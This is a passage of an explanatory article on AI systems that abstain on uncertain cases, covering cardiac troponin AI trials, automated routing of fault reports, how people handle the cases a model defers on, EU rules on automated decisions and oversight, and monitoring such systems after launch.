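A trial in South Australia tested a different AI system that helps doctors interpret troponin results. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department*, the trial enrolled 14,131 patients at 12 hospitals, half of which received the system. The investigators say the system influenced doctors' decisions, but patients' outcomes didn't improve. The trial wasn't designed to test a second attempt, so it provides little evidence about that part of CoDE-ACS.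 It is still a reason not to assume that better classification will lead to better care.

### Earlier retests that saved no time

The evidence on when to repeat the blood test is much stronger. The PRESC1SE-MI trial, published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, compared repeating the test after one hour with repeating it after three. Hospitals switched from the three-hour pathway to the one-hour pathway at different, randomly chosen times. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports results for 67,624 emergency visits at 20 hospitals in 11 countries.

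Testing earlier was about as safe as testing later. Patients died or had a new heart attack within 30 days after 1.1% of visits with the one-hour pathway and 1.2% with the three-hour pathway. But testing two hours earlier did not shorten the median stay in the emergency department, which was 309 minutes in both groups.

One reason is that staff often didn't do the second test an hour after the first. According to the University of Basel (2026), which helped run the trial, they took only about a third of the second blood samples within the recommended time. But they took them significantly earlier than before, so this can't be the whole explanation. The investigators suspect that specialist reviews, admission procedures and a lack of free beds had more effect on how long patients stayed.

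A smaller English trial gives an idea of how this happens. In the American College of Cardiology's *MACROS-2* (2026), 3,543 patients at two emergency departments had their second test after one hour or three. The laboratory typically took 81 minutes to return a result, so the second result would arrive about 2 hours and 20 minutes after the first sample in the one-hour group and about 4 hours and 20 minutes after it in the three-hour group. Only the earlier test could help doctors send a patient home within four hours. Yet they sent home about 22% of patients within four hours in the one-hour group and 19% in the three-hour group, a difference that could be due to chance.

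An analysis of five randomised trials, covering 110,933 visits, also found no reduction in the average stay. Rates of death and new heart attacks were low with the one-hour pathway, but the European Society of Cardiology's *PRESC1SE-MI and meta-analysis* notes that the combined safety estimate was imprecise.

Some trials of faster diagnosis did shorten stays. In a 2019 trial that Chapman and Mills describe, patients on the one-hour pathway typically left after 4.6 hours, compared with 5.6 hours under standard care. But standard care in that trial also used a different troponin limit, so the time between tests wasn't the only difference. In a newer Australian trial that Lesnick summarises, patients with a very low first result could skip the second test, and hospital stays were 3.6 hours shorter on average. Settling clear cases on the first attempt may therefore save more time than making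 the second attempt sooner.

The same limit applies to fault reports. Work on a report begins only when the program has routed it and the receiving department is ready to look at it. Suppose a company moves the second attempt from 10 a.m. to 8 a.m., but the radio department hands out new work at 11. The report reaches the department two hours earlier, but an engineer still starts on it at the same time. But if the responsible team is in another time zone and its working day ends at 9 a.m. by the company's clock, the earlier attempt could save almost a full day.

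Before changing the schedule, a company can check this in the change history of old reports, which shows when each one reached the right department and when somebody there first worked on it. If most of the delay comes after routing, an earlier second attempt won't help much, and the company would overestimate the cost of waiting, w, if it counted every hour in the queue as an hour lost.

### The danger of retrying until confident

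If a second attempt is useful, it may seem sensible to keep trying until the score passes the threshold. But every attempt is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose a wrong answer has a 2% chance each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it passes at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.98^n

This is 9.6% after five attempts and 38% after 24. A system that scores cases every hour makes 24 attempts in a day.

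Real attempts are rarely independent, because most of the information stays the same. If a program like TRR scores an unchanged report again, it gets the same score, and the chance of a mistake remains 2% however often it tries. Most systems are somewhere between these extremes. For example, suppose 90% of wrong answers can never pass, but the other 10% come from misleading reports and have a 20% chance of passing on each attempt. The average chance that a wrong answer passes on one attempt is still 2%.

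| Chance that a wrong answer has passed after | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 2% | 4% | 9.6% | 38% |
| A few misleading reports | 2% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Identical attempts | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Correlation therefore limits the damage, but it also concentrates the mistakes. In the middle row, almost every misleading report ends up in the wrong department within a day. To calculate its risk, a company has to replay the whole sequence and count how often a wrong answer passes the threshold on any attempt, because the error rate of one attempt isn't enough.

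Retrying also lets more right answers through, so the selective risk may rise more slowly than the table suggests. At a threshold of 0.8, the program left 60 reports in the queue. Its best guess was right for 35 of them and wrong for 25. Suppose the program scores them again every hour without new information, and random variation gives each right answer a 10% chance of passing and each wrong answer a 2% chance.

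| | After 1 retry | After 5 retries | After 24 retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports routed so far | 4 | 17 | 42 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 13% | 14% | 23% |
| Share wrong among those routed in the latest retry | 13% | 17% | 50% |

Right answers tend to pass sooner, so wrong ones make up a growing share of the queue. By the last retry, the program's judgment of whether its answer is right is no better than a coin toss, even though its threshold is still 0.8. The total error rate of 23% does not show this decline, just as the overall precision of CoDE-ACS did not show the lower precision of its second attempt.

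Language models are especially prone to this problem because they can give different answers to the same question. If an operator samples five answers and acts on the first one with a high score, each sample is another chance to pass the threshold by luck. It is safer to combine all five into one score, for instance by measuring how often they agree, and compare that score with the threshold once.

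Real new information doesn't carry the same risk if the score takes proper account of everything known so far, including the earlier attempts. Whenever such a score reaches 0.8, the answer is right at least 80% of the time, however many attempts came before. This also limits how often scores should rise. If the radio department has a score of 0.2, it will turn out to be responsible in 20% of such cases. Let r be the share of cases in which its score later reaches 0.8. The department is responsible in at least 80% of those, so

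0.8r ≤ 0.2

r ≤ 0.25

If its score later reaches 0.8 in clearly more than a quarter of such cases, the scores are too noisy or too high. The company can check this in a snapshot replay with as many attempts as it wants to allow.

### Rules for operating the second attempt

These results support five rules for a company that routes fault reports. Nobody has tested the rules together, so the case for each depends on the arithmetic above and on results from related systems.

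The first rule is to retry only when there is new information. The program can check for it on a schedule, for example at 8 a.m. after the pre-screening meeting, but it should skip any report that hasn't changed. The company also needs to define what counts as a change, which usually includes new comments and test results but not status changes or spelling corrections.

The program's own output must not count as new information. If the input to a second attempt included TRR's notes suggesting likely modules, for example, the program's first guess would make it more confident in the same guess. The company can remove such notes automatically. Engineers' notes that repeat the guess, such as "probably radio, as the tool suggests", are harder to deal with, which is one reason to train and test the model on notes written while the program is in use.

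A lack of change can be informative. A troponin level that is still low is better evidence after three hours than after one, and both CoDE-ACS and Champetier and colleagues' second model account for the timing of the tests. Similarly, if pre-screeners from every module have looked at a report and none has claimed it, that could help identify the right module. The model can use this only if its input shows that the pre-screening happened and its training data included such cases.

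The second rule is to set a maximum number of attempts. For fault reports with one round of notes each morning, two attempts are probably enough. DeepCT's results suggest that later attempts may add little. The company also has to check that each extra attempt is accurate enough, with fewer cases left to check it on. A company with more frequent updates can use a replay to find the first attempt that routes reports too inaccurately, and stop before it.

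When the attempts run out, the case should get a different kind of examination. In the 0/1-hour pathway, patients who are still in neither the low nor the high group stay under observation, and doctors use further tests and their own judgement instead of repeating the same decision every hour.

The third rule is to set a deadline after which the case goes to the fallback. A maximum number of attempts isn't enough, because a report that never gets a note never gets a second attempt. The deadline should run from when the report was submitted. If it ran from the latest change, every new comment would postpone it, and the most discussed reports could wait longest. Ericsson's 10:30 meeting would be a natural deadline for reports that arrive overnight. Very urgent reports may need a much earlier deadline, or no second attempt.

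The deadline should also apply if the program fails. If the model crashes at 7:55, the coordinators should still find every open report on their list at 10:30. The simplest way to ensure this is to put each leftover report on the coordinators' list immediately and remove it only once the program has routed it.

The fourth rule is never to override a person's assignment silently. People may know things that aren't in the report, for instance from a phone call. Similarly, in *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, the plan for a hospital trial in Asia, doctors may overrule any of the pathway's recommendations.

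The program can easily override a person's decision by accident. Suppose it reads an unassigned report at 7:59:58, a pre-screener claims the report a second later, and the program sends it to another department at 8:00. To prevent this, the database should accept the program's assignment only if nobody has changed the assignment since the program read the report. If the program is very confident that a person chose the wrong department, it can add a comment suggesting another and leave the report where it is. Likewise, if a department returns a report that the program sent there, the program can comment but should not reassign it. Otherwise, the report could go back and forth indefinitely.

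The fifth rule is to record every attempt, including those on which the program abstained. For the report about dropped calls, the log might look like this:

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 23:10 | 08:00 |
| Input | Original report | Original report and engineer's note |
| Model version | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Best answer | Radio | Radio |
| Confidence score | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 |
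| Action | Abstained | Routed |

Many systems would overwrite the 0.55 with the 0.91. The company would then be unable to tell that this was a leftover case, and would count it with reports that scored 0.91 on arrival. It needs both scores to calculate the second attempt's error rate and to recalibrate that attempt on the right cases. The model version matters too, because an update can raise a score even if nobody has added anything useful to the report.

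## People who handle the cases the system passes over

If the system still abstains at the final stage, a person has to decide the case. People therefore see fewer cases, but harder ones on average, so their accuracy across all past cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on these.

### Fewer cases, but harder ones

In the example of the hundred fault reports, manual routing takes an average of 12 minutes per report. Suppose coordinators spend 3 of those minutes routing the report. The other 9 are lost to mistakes, because coordinators misroute 15% of reports and each mistake wastes 60 minutes. At a threshold of 0.8, the program routes 40 reports and gets 4 wrong. How much the program helps depends on which reports the coordinators would have misrouted.

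| | Coordinators equally accurate on all reports | Coordinators better on the 40 easy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators' mistakes on the 40 reports the program takes | 6 | 2 |
| Coordinators' mistakes on the other 60 | 9 | 13 |
| Total mistakes without the program | 15 | 15 |
| Total mistakes with the program | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 13 = 17 |
| Total time without the program | 1,200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
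| Total time with the program | 960 minutes | 1,200 minutes |

The coordinators' average is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand column the program saves no time overall. It saves them 120 minutes of routing work but adds two mistakes, which waste 120 minutes.

The company should therefore estimate the fallback time h separately for different confidence scores. In the right-hand column, h is only 6 minutes for the 40 easy reports, so their threshold should be 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. With that threshold, the total falls to 1,140 minutes if the coordinators' two mistakes are spread evenly over those reports. The company can estimate h from old reports if the database shows where the coordinators first sent them.

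People often struggle with the same cases as the model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a model that looks for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The model abstained on about 1% of photographs. It was right on 97.8% of the rest, but would have been right on only 57.7% of the ones it abstained on. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of a broader set of photographs. The researchers showed 80 of the photographs the model had abstained on, without comment, to people recruited online, who were right 58.4% of the time. These weren't the same volunteers, and the researchers had picked the 80 so that the model was wrong on half, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop. But people were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and only 50.5% of those it got wrong,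 which is no better than guessing.

Harder cases also take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that the system would cut the time people spend on photographs from 302 hours a month to 3. The 302 hours assume ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs, but they also estimate that an easy photograph takes only one second. Counting the easy photographs at one second each lowers the starting point to about 33 hours, so the system would cut the work by 91% while removing 99% of the photographs.

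### A lopsided mix of cases

Abstention can also change which kinds of cases people see. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model handled the 25% of digestive tract images it was most certain about. It was good at recognising normal tissue, so most of the abnormalities it hadn't yet found were in the 75% left for experts.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in chest X-rays. The rarer of two diagnoses made up about 3% of the training images. When a system with an ordinary confidence threshold abstained on 10% of all X-rays, it abstained on 48% of those with the rarer diagnosis.

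They then tested how a lopsided mix affects people. They asked 226 participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". A system had abstained on every picture. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Participants got no feedback.

People were less accurate on whichever type of galaxy was more common. They recognised 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix, but 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were. The pictures came from the same collection, so differences in difficulty don't explain this. Overall accuracy was 75% in the even mix and about 65% in the other two mixes, but the main analysis found no significant overall difference between the groups.

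This may be because participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run before a participant switched to the other answer, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. Coordinators might similarly hesitate to send a tenth report in a row to the radio department. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, but their experiment didn't include one.

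Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when handling cases a system had passed to them than when handling randomly chosen ones.

### Telling people that the system abstained

Bondi and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the difficult photographs. Each of their 198 participants saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess and 20 with both. The table shows how often participants were right. The figures for the guess are calculated from the study's published averages.

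| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Told that the model had deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

People gave better answers when they were told that the model had deferred, but worse ones when they were shown its guess. The researchers think the message made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure how long anyone took. They also doubt that the same pattern will appear in other tasks. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but their results differed in other ways.

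In a hospital task, a similar message had a harmful side effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with sudden breathing failure, described in cases based on real records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and each illness had its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A randomly chosen half saw all the model's predictions for these six. The other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The results below cover only illnesses for which the system would withhold the prediction.

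| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Told that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The difference between 55% and 62% correct decisions could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. All the clinicians worked without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed.

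Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the illness, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The model's other predictions for the same patient remained visible, which may have made the illnesses without a prediction seem less likely. That could explain why the message did more harm here than with the photographs, which involved only one question. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the others. But the experienced group was small and differed in other ways, such as age.

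A fault-routing program could cause the same misunderstanding if it lists two likely departments and leaves out the rest. "No department chosen yet. Any department is possible" is clearer than "No match found". A company should test the wording on its own staff, because the two experiments had conflicting results.

Abstention may also affect how people treat the system's advice when they do get it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group always got advice, while the other got none on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups then got advice on the last two. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had experienced abstention followed this final advice more often (53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2%) and found the tasks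 less mentally demanding. The other participants followed it slightly less often after abstention (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but this difference could be due to chance.

Senior engineers might therefore pay more attention to a program that doesn't comment on every report. In an exploratory analysis, the confident participants' final answers improved relative to everyone else's. But the advice in this experiment was always good, so following it more often could only help. With a real program, senior engineers might also follow more of its bad advice.

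### Showing a low-confidence guess

A guess can save time by giving the coordinator a place to start, especially with about twenty departments to choose from. It can also mislead. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, when people saw a guess without being told that the model had deferred, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points if the guess was right and fell by 8.7 points if it was wrong. Let a be the share of guesses that are right. Showing them improves accuracy only if

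5.1a > 8.7(1 − a)

a > 0.63

At a threshold of 0.8, the program leaves 60 reports in the queue, and its best guess is right on 35 of them, or 58%. By this measure, the company should not show all of these guesses, but it could show those with a score of 0.75. The 63% figure comes from one task with photographs, so a company would have to measure its own. The calculation also ignores the time a guess saves.

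A model's guesses are more useful when it is much more accurate than the person. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people first answered difficult questions alone and got 37.0% right. After seeing the answers of an AI with a reported accuracy of about 76%, they got 49.8% right. Explanations of those answers didn't help further. The model's advantage will usually be smaller on leftover cases, since those are where its confidence is lowest.

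A system can also decide case by case whether to show its guess. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen in which people estimated the risk in releasing defendants before trial. The system showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

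People who interpret a case correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate when they decide what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested doctors in training on breast images, some of which came with a misleading AI estimate of cancer risk. The doctors changed the treatment plan to match the misleading estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right diagnostic category.

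### When the guess comes back in a note

If engineers can see the guess, their notes may echo it and mislead the second attempt. Suppose the program's first guess is radio, at 0.55, for 100 reports, and radio is responsible for 55 of them. Engineers who haven't seen the guess name radio in 80% of those 55 reports and 20% of the other 45. They are right 44 times and wrong 9 times when they name radio, so a report with a note naming radio should get a score of 44/53 = 0.83. Now suppose the company starts showing the guess, and some engineers repeat it.

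| Share of engineers who repeat the guess | Notes naming radio | Of these, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 9 | 83% |
| 20% | 62 | 16 | 74% |
| 50% | 77 | 27 | 65% |

A program trained on independent notes gives all these reports a confidence score of 0.83 and routes them. If half the engineers repeat the guess, the program misroutes three times as many reports, but its confidence score stays the same. The middle row is probably more realistic. Showing the guess there raises the share of notes that agree with it by 9 percentage points, close to the average increase of 8 points in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, the increase was almost 12 points when people were unsure of their own answer.

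Retraining the program on the new notes would correct the scores but not recover the lost information. In the last two rows, the program would learn that such a note supports only 74% or 65% confidence, and at a threshold of 0.8 it would route none of these reports. Keeping the notes independent is better.

The simplest way is to collect the note before showing the guess. The engineer reads the report, writes the note and names a department if possible. The system saves this version, then reveals the guess. Any later additions go into a separate field that the second attempt doesn't use. The saved version should include the engineer's choice of department as well as the findings because, as with the breast images, the guess may affect only the final choice.

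Alternatively, the company can hide the guess from pre-screeners and show it only to the coordinators, after the second attempt. The guess then can't affect the program's score, though it can still mislead the coordinators. Asking engineers for observations, such as "the first errors come from the radio unit", should also help, because they can't produce an observation just by copying a department's name. If some engineers need to see the guess early, the system can record who saw it so that the model can learn to give their notes less weight.

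The experiments support parts of these designs. Bondi and colleagues tested hiding the guess, and Noti and Chen tested asking for an estimate before deciding whether to show the score. Both measured the accuracy of people's answers, but neither measured how people's notes affected a model's later scores. A company can measure the effect of showing the guess on its engineers' notes by hiding it on a random half of its leftover reports. If engineers name the guessed department in their notes clearly more often when they can see the guess, some of them are repeating it.

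### Decisions about people

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on people or affect them in a similarly significant way. Approving a loan or refusing a benefit can have such effects, whereas routing a fault report decides nothing about a person. The article applies to each decision separately, so a staged system can make restricted decisions even if people handle most of its cases.

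| What happens to an application | Is it a solely automated decision? |
|---|---|
| The system approves or refuses it on the first attempt | Yes |
| The system abstains, and a caseworker examines the application and decides | Normally no |
| The system abstains, and a caseworker routinely approves whatever it suggests | Probably yes |
| A caseworker adds a note, and the system decides on the second attempt | Probably yes, because the caseworker didn't make the decision |
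| Nobody looks at it before the deadline, and the system refuses it | Yes |

Europe's data protection authorities count a person's involvement in a decision only if that person has the authority and competence to change it and considers the relevant information. Showing a low-confidence score to a caseworker can therefore create a legal problem as well as a practical one. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding on a contract.

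Article 22 makes no exception for favourable decisions, so a system that can only approve applications may fall under it. It allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation therefore needs staff for cases the system has decided as well as those on which it abstained. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

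The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member governments agreed on their position in October 2026. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* still described the changes as proposals on 23 November, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including most systems for credit scoring and for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Developers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much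 on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every credit or benefits decision, so the first attempt can be automatic. But abstaining on uncertain cases isn't enough to satisfy the article, because somebody must also be able to oversee the cases on which the system acts.

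These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them from August 2026. The new date for high-risk uses such as credit and benefits is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to automated decisions, so an organisation can't wait until then to deal with them.

It is also unclear how organisations will prove that their oversight works. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and pays too little attention to how a system's design and the circumstances of its use cause automation bias. The experiments with deferral messages support this concern, since a few words on the screen changed the mistakes people made. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from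 simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight is effective. To run such an experiment on a staged system, an organisation could give caseworkers past leftover cases with known outcomes, show them the system's guess on a random half, and compare their mistakes with and without the guess.

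## Checking the system after launch

A system that passed its tests can still get worse after launch because the cases and the company change. To notice this in time, the company should track five measures separately for each attempt: coverage, selective risk, calibration, time to settlement (from submission until the right department has the case or a person decides it), and the share of reversals (automatic actions that somebody undoes).

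| Measure | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A sudden rise can mean overconfidence. A fall on the second attempt can mean that notes have stopped arriving. |
| Selective risk | It rises for one department, or for cases just above the threshold. |
| Calibration | Answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 80% of the time. |
| Time to settlement | Coverage stays the same while leftover cases wait longer. |
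| Reversals | Several come from one department within days, or they stop although mistakes continue. |

The company knows its coverage the same day and usually sees reversals within days. Selective risk takes longer to measure because somebody has to resolve the case first. *Automated Issue Assignment* (2021), the developers' account of the program IssueTAG at İşbank, calculates accuracy by the day an issue arrived instead of the day a team closed it. That way, a problem with the model appears under the date it began.

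One measure can also get worse while another improves, so tracking accuracy alone can miss a gain. When IssueTAG took over from the bank's clerks, average daily accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.1%, but the average time to close an issue also fell, from 3.26 days to 2.61. The bank changed how teams pass on misrouted issues during the same period, so IssueTAG may not explain all of the time saved.

### Problems that averages hide

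A line manager in Ericsson's low-level module told Borg and colleagues that when a new kind of fault appears, five very similar reports may arrive within a week, and TRR sends them all to the same wrong place. He said TRR couldn't distinguish between radio as a product, the radio software and the physical radio unit, and sent everything to the software team. For a time, the radio department asked the developers to switch off automatic routing to it.

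A small batch of similar mistakes hardly affects the overall error rate. Suppose a program routes 40 reports a day and gets 10% wrong, which makes about 20 mistakes in a five-day week. Five more mistakes raise the week's error rate to 12.5%, and chance alone produces a week at least that bad about one time in seven. Counting reversals by department and checking whether the returned reports resemble each other would reveal the problem much sooner.

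A reorganisation can make old labels wrong. Before İşbank introduced IssueTAG, it moved part of its core banking system off mainframes and gave one team's work to three new teams. The clerks' accuracy fell from 88.9% to 81.9% and took about two and a half months to recover. The change affected only 19% of issues, so if it caused the whole drop, accuracy on those issues fell by about 37 percentage points. A program trained on the old issues would make the same mistakes with high confidence.

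Old cases become less useful for training even without a big reorganisation. When IssueTAG's developers trained models on a single month of issues, the models were right 73% of the time in the following month, on average. A model tested on issues a year newer than its training data was right only 52% of the time. Models trained on the previous twelve months were right 82% of the time, so the bank decided to use a year of issues and retrain every month.

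Sometimes the measurement is wrong instead of the program. Ericsson's database records small organisational units, which the developers match to the modules that TRR predicts. If Ericsson creates a new unit and nobody adds it to the list of matches, TRR's measured accuracy can fall until somebody notices.

The developers of IssueTAG also built an alarm for lasting changes in daily accuracy. In simulations, it detected a sudden drop of 5 percentage points after 2.7 days on average, and took 31 days when the same drop was spread over 100 days. According to *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging* (2023), IssueTAG had assigned 301,752 issues by November 2021, and it retrains its models when accuracy starts to fall.

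The simulations assume that each day's accuracy is available immediately and normally varies with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. This is plausible for a bank with hundreds of issues a day. But if a second attempt routes 20 reports a day with a 10% error rate, chance alone gives a standard deviation of almost 7 points. The same alarm would then take much longer to detect a problem, or would raise many false alarms.

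Lowering a threshold lets the program handle more cases immediately, but the company may not discover the additional errors for weeks. In the example of the hundred reports, moving from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 20 reports on the first day, and the program gets five of them wrong. When Ericsson lowered its thresholds in 2020, it was also introducing many 5G systems, which made it harder to tell which change had affected the results. A company should adjust thresholds when little else is changing, if it can, and measure the additional cases separately.

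### When mistakes become training data

Suppose the program routes 1,000 reports and sends 80 to the wrong department. The departments return 40 of these and close the other 40, perhaps because they find a workaround or can't reproduce the fault. If the company counts the department that closed a report as the right one, it will measure an error rate of 4% instead of 8%. The next model will also learn from 40 wrong labels and may become more confident about the same mistakes.

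IssueTAG's developers used the team that closed an issue as the correct answer for both training and monitoring. Ericsson measures accuracy in a similar way, and its misrouted reports tend to stay with the wrong team. Ericsson now retrains TRR every week instead of every quarter, so a mistake could affect the model soon after somebody closes the report.

Neither study measures how often this happens. If the wrong team fixes the fault, the label may be useful, because that team has shown it can do the work. The problem is more serious when an action prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. For example, a lender that automatically refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

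The same mistakes often recur in Mozilla's bug reports. Xing, Peng and colleagues, in *Reducing Bug Triaging Confusion by Learning from Mistakes*, examined 124,477 bugs in 186 components of six Mozilla products. People had moved 38,374 of them (30.8%) to another component at least once, and these took 2.9 times as long to close as the others. The moves followed 8,487 different paths between components. Only 2.4% of the moved bugs followed a path that no other bug took, while one path, between two password-related components, occurred 269 times.

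Some of the mistakes came from BugBug. One report was about a password that looked too short in a certain font. BugBug recommended the component for displaying text, probably because the report contained words such as "font" and "display". The person who filed the report followed the recommendation. The developers of that component then passed the report to another wrong component, and it took a day to reach the one responsible for the password page.

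Xing and colleagues don't count how many mistakes BugBug caused. The 30.8% figure isn't its error rate, because it includes bugs that people deliberately filed in a general category for somebody else to sort. They also say that bugs move about as often as in earlier studies, despite the use of machine learning. But about 80% of the closed bugs they used to test their own method date from before BugBug was a year old, so the comparison is weak evidence of BugBug's effect.

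One paper suggests learning from wrong assignments as well as right ones. Its model uses the history of moves between components, together with descriptions of what each component does, and was more than 20% more accurate than BugBug. A company can use this approach only if it records every assignment, because the final department alone doesn't show the earlier mistakes. The model also can't learn from a mistake that nobody corrected.

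### Sending confident cases to people at random

To find uncorrected mistakes, the company can send coordinators a random sample of the reports the program is confident about. The program records where it would have sent each report but leaves the decision to the coordinators. These audits also provide labels that the program's actions haven't influenced.

As in shadow mode, the coordinators shouldn't see the program's answer. In a test at İşbank, 14 employees judged 130 of IssueTAG's assignments, each shown with a list of the words that had influenced it. Thirteen of the assignments were wrong, and the employees rated ten of those as trustworthy or very trustworthy. The developers think the issues lacked information needed to find the right team. An auditor may therefore approve a wrong answer if it looks plausible, or if they have only the original report to judge it by.

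Coordinators also make mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the program is wrong. A senior engineer should judge the correct decision in these cases after the investigation, when more is known about the fault. The engineer should also check some cases where the program and the coordinators agree, since both can make the same mistake.

Suppose the error rate was 5% at launch and the company wants to detect a rise to 8%. In 400 audited cases, it would expect 20 mistakes at the old rate and 32 at the new one, so it can set the alarm at 28 mistakes. If the rate is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If the rate has risen to 8%, the chance of detecting the rise is about 79%. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 590 cases.

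The number of cases depends on how small a change the company wants to detect, and hardly at all on how many cases the program handles. A small system therefore has to audit a larger share of its cases or wait longer. If the first attempt routes 40 reports a day and the second routes 20, collecting 400 audits for each takes this long:

| Share of confident cases audited | First attempt | Second attempt |
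|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 working days | 400 working days |
| 10% | 100 working days | 200 working days |
| 25% | 40 working days | 80 working days |

Auditing 400 reports at 12 minutes each takes 80 hours. But without audits, an extra 3 percentage points of errors would waste 30 hours for every 1,000 reports routed, if each mistake takes 60 minutes to fix. A company could start by auditing 25% of reports and reduce the share once it has confidence in the system.

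The team running the system should decide in advance when to check the results. If it runs a separate test every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The team can use a stricter limit for each test, or treat the first alarm as a reason to audit more decisions before changing anything.

### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

An overall error rate can improve while the system gets worse for some people. Take 900 reports from a company's main site and 100 from a site it has recently bought, where engineers use some technical terms differently:

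| | Right without a threshold | Right at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Main site | 720 of 900 (80%) | 430 of 450 (96%) |
| New site | 45 of 100 (45%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Both sites | 765 of 1,000 (77%) | 439 of 480 (91%) |

The threshold makes the program look much better overall, but the program makes mistakes on a larger share of the reports it acts on from the new site.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in practice. They tested five datasets of celebrity photographs, bird photographs, chest X-rays, online comments, and sentence pairs. In each, models can learn a shortcut that usually works. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose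 illness doctors may not have noticed yet.

Abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy in all five collections, but its effect on the group with the lowest accuracy varied. On the celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On three other collections, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases the model answered fell to half, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

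To explain this, Jones and colleagues arrange each group's cases on a scale from confidently wrong, through uncertain, to confidently correct. A threshold removes the cases in the middle, so the remaining answers are mainly correct if most of the group's cases are on the correct side, but mainly wrong if a shortcut has moved most of them to the wrong side. They prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy for groups that start above 50% and steadily reduces it for groups that start below.

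A training method that concentrates on the group with the highest error gave the groups similar accuracy before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all of them, although small gaps remained on the bird photographs and X-rays. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

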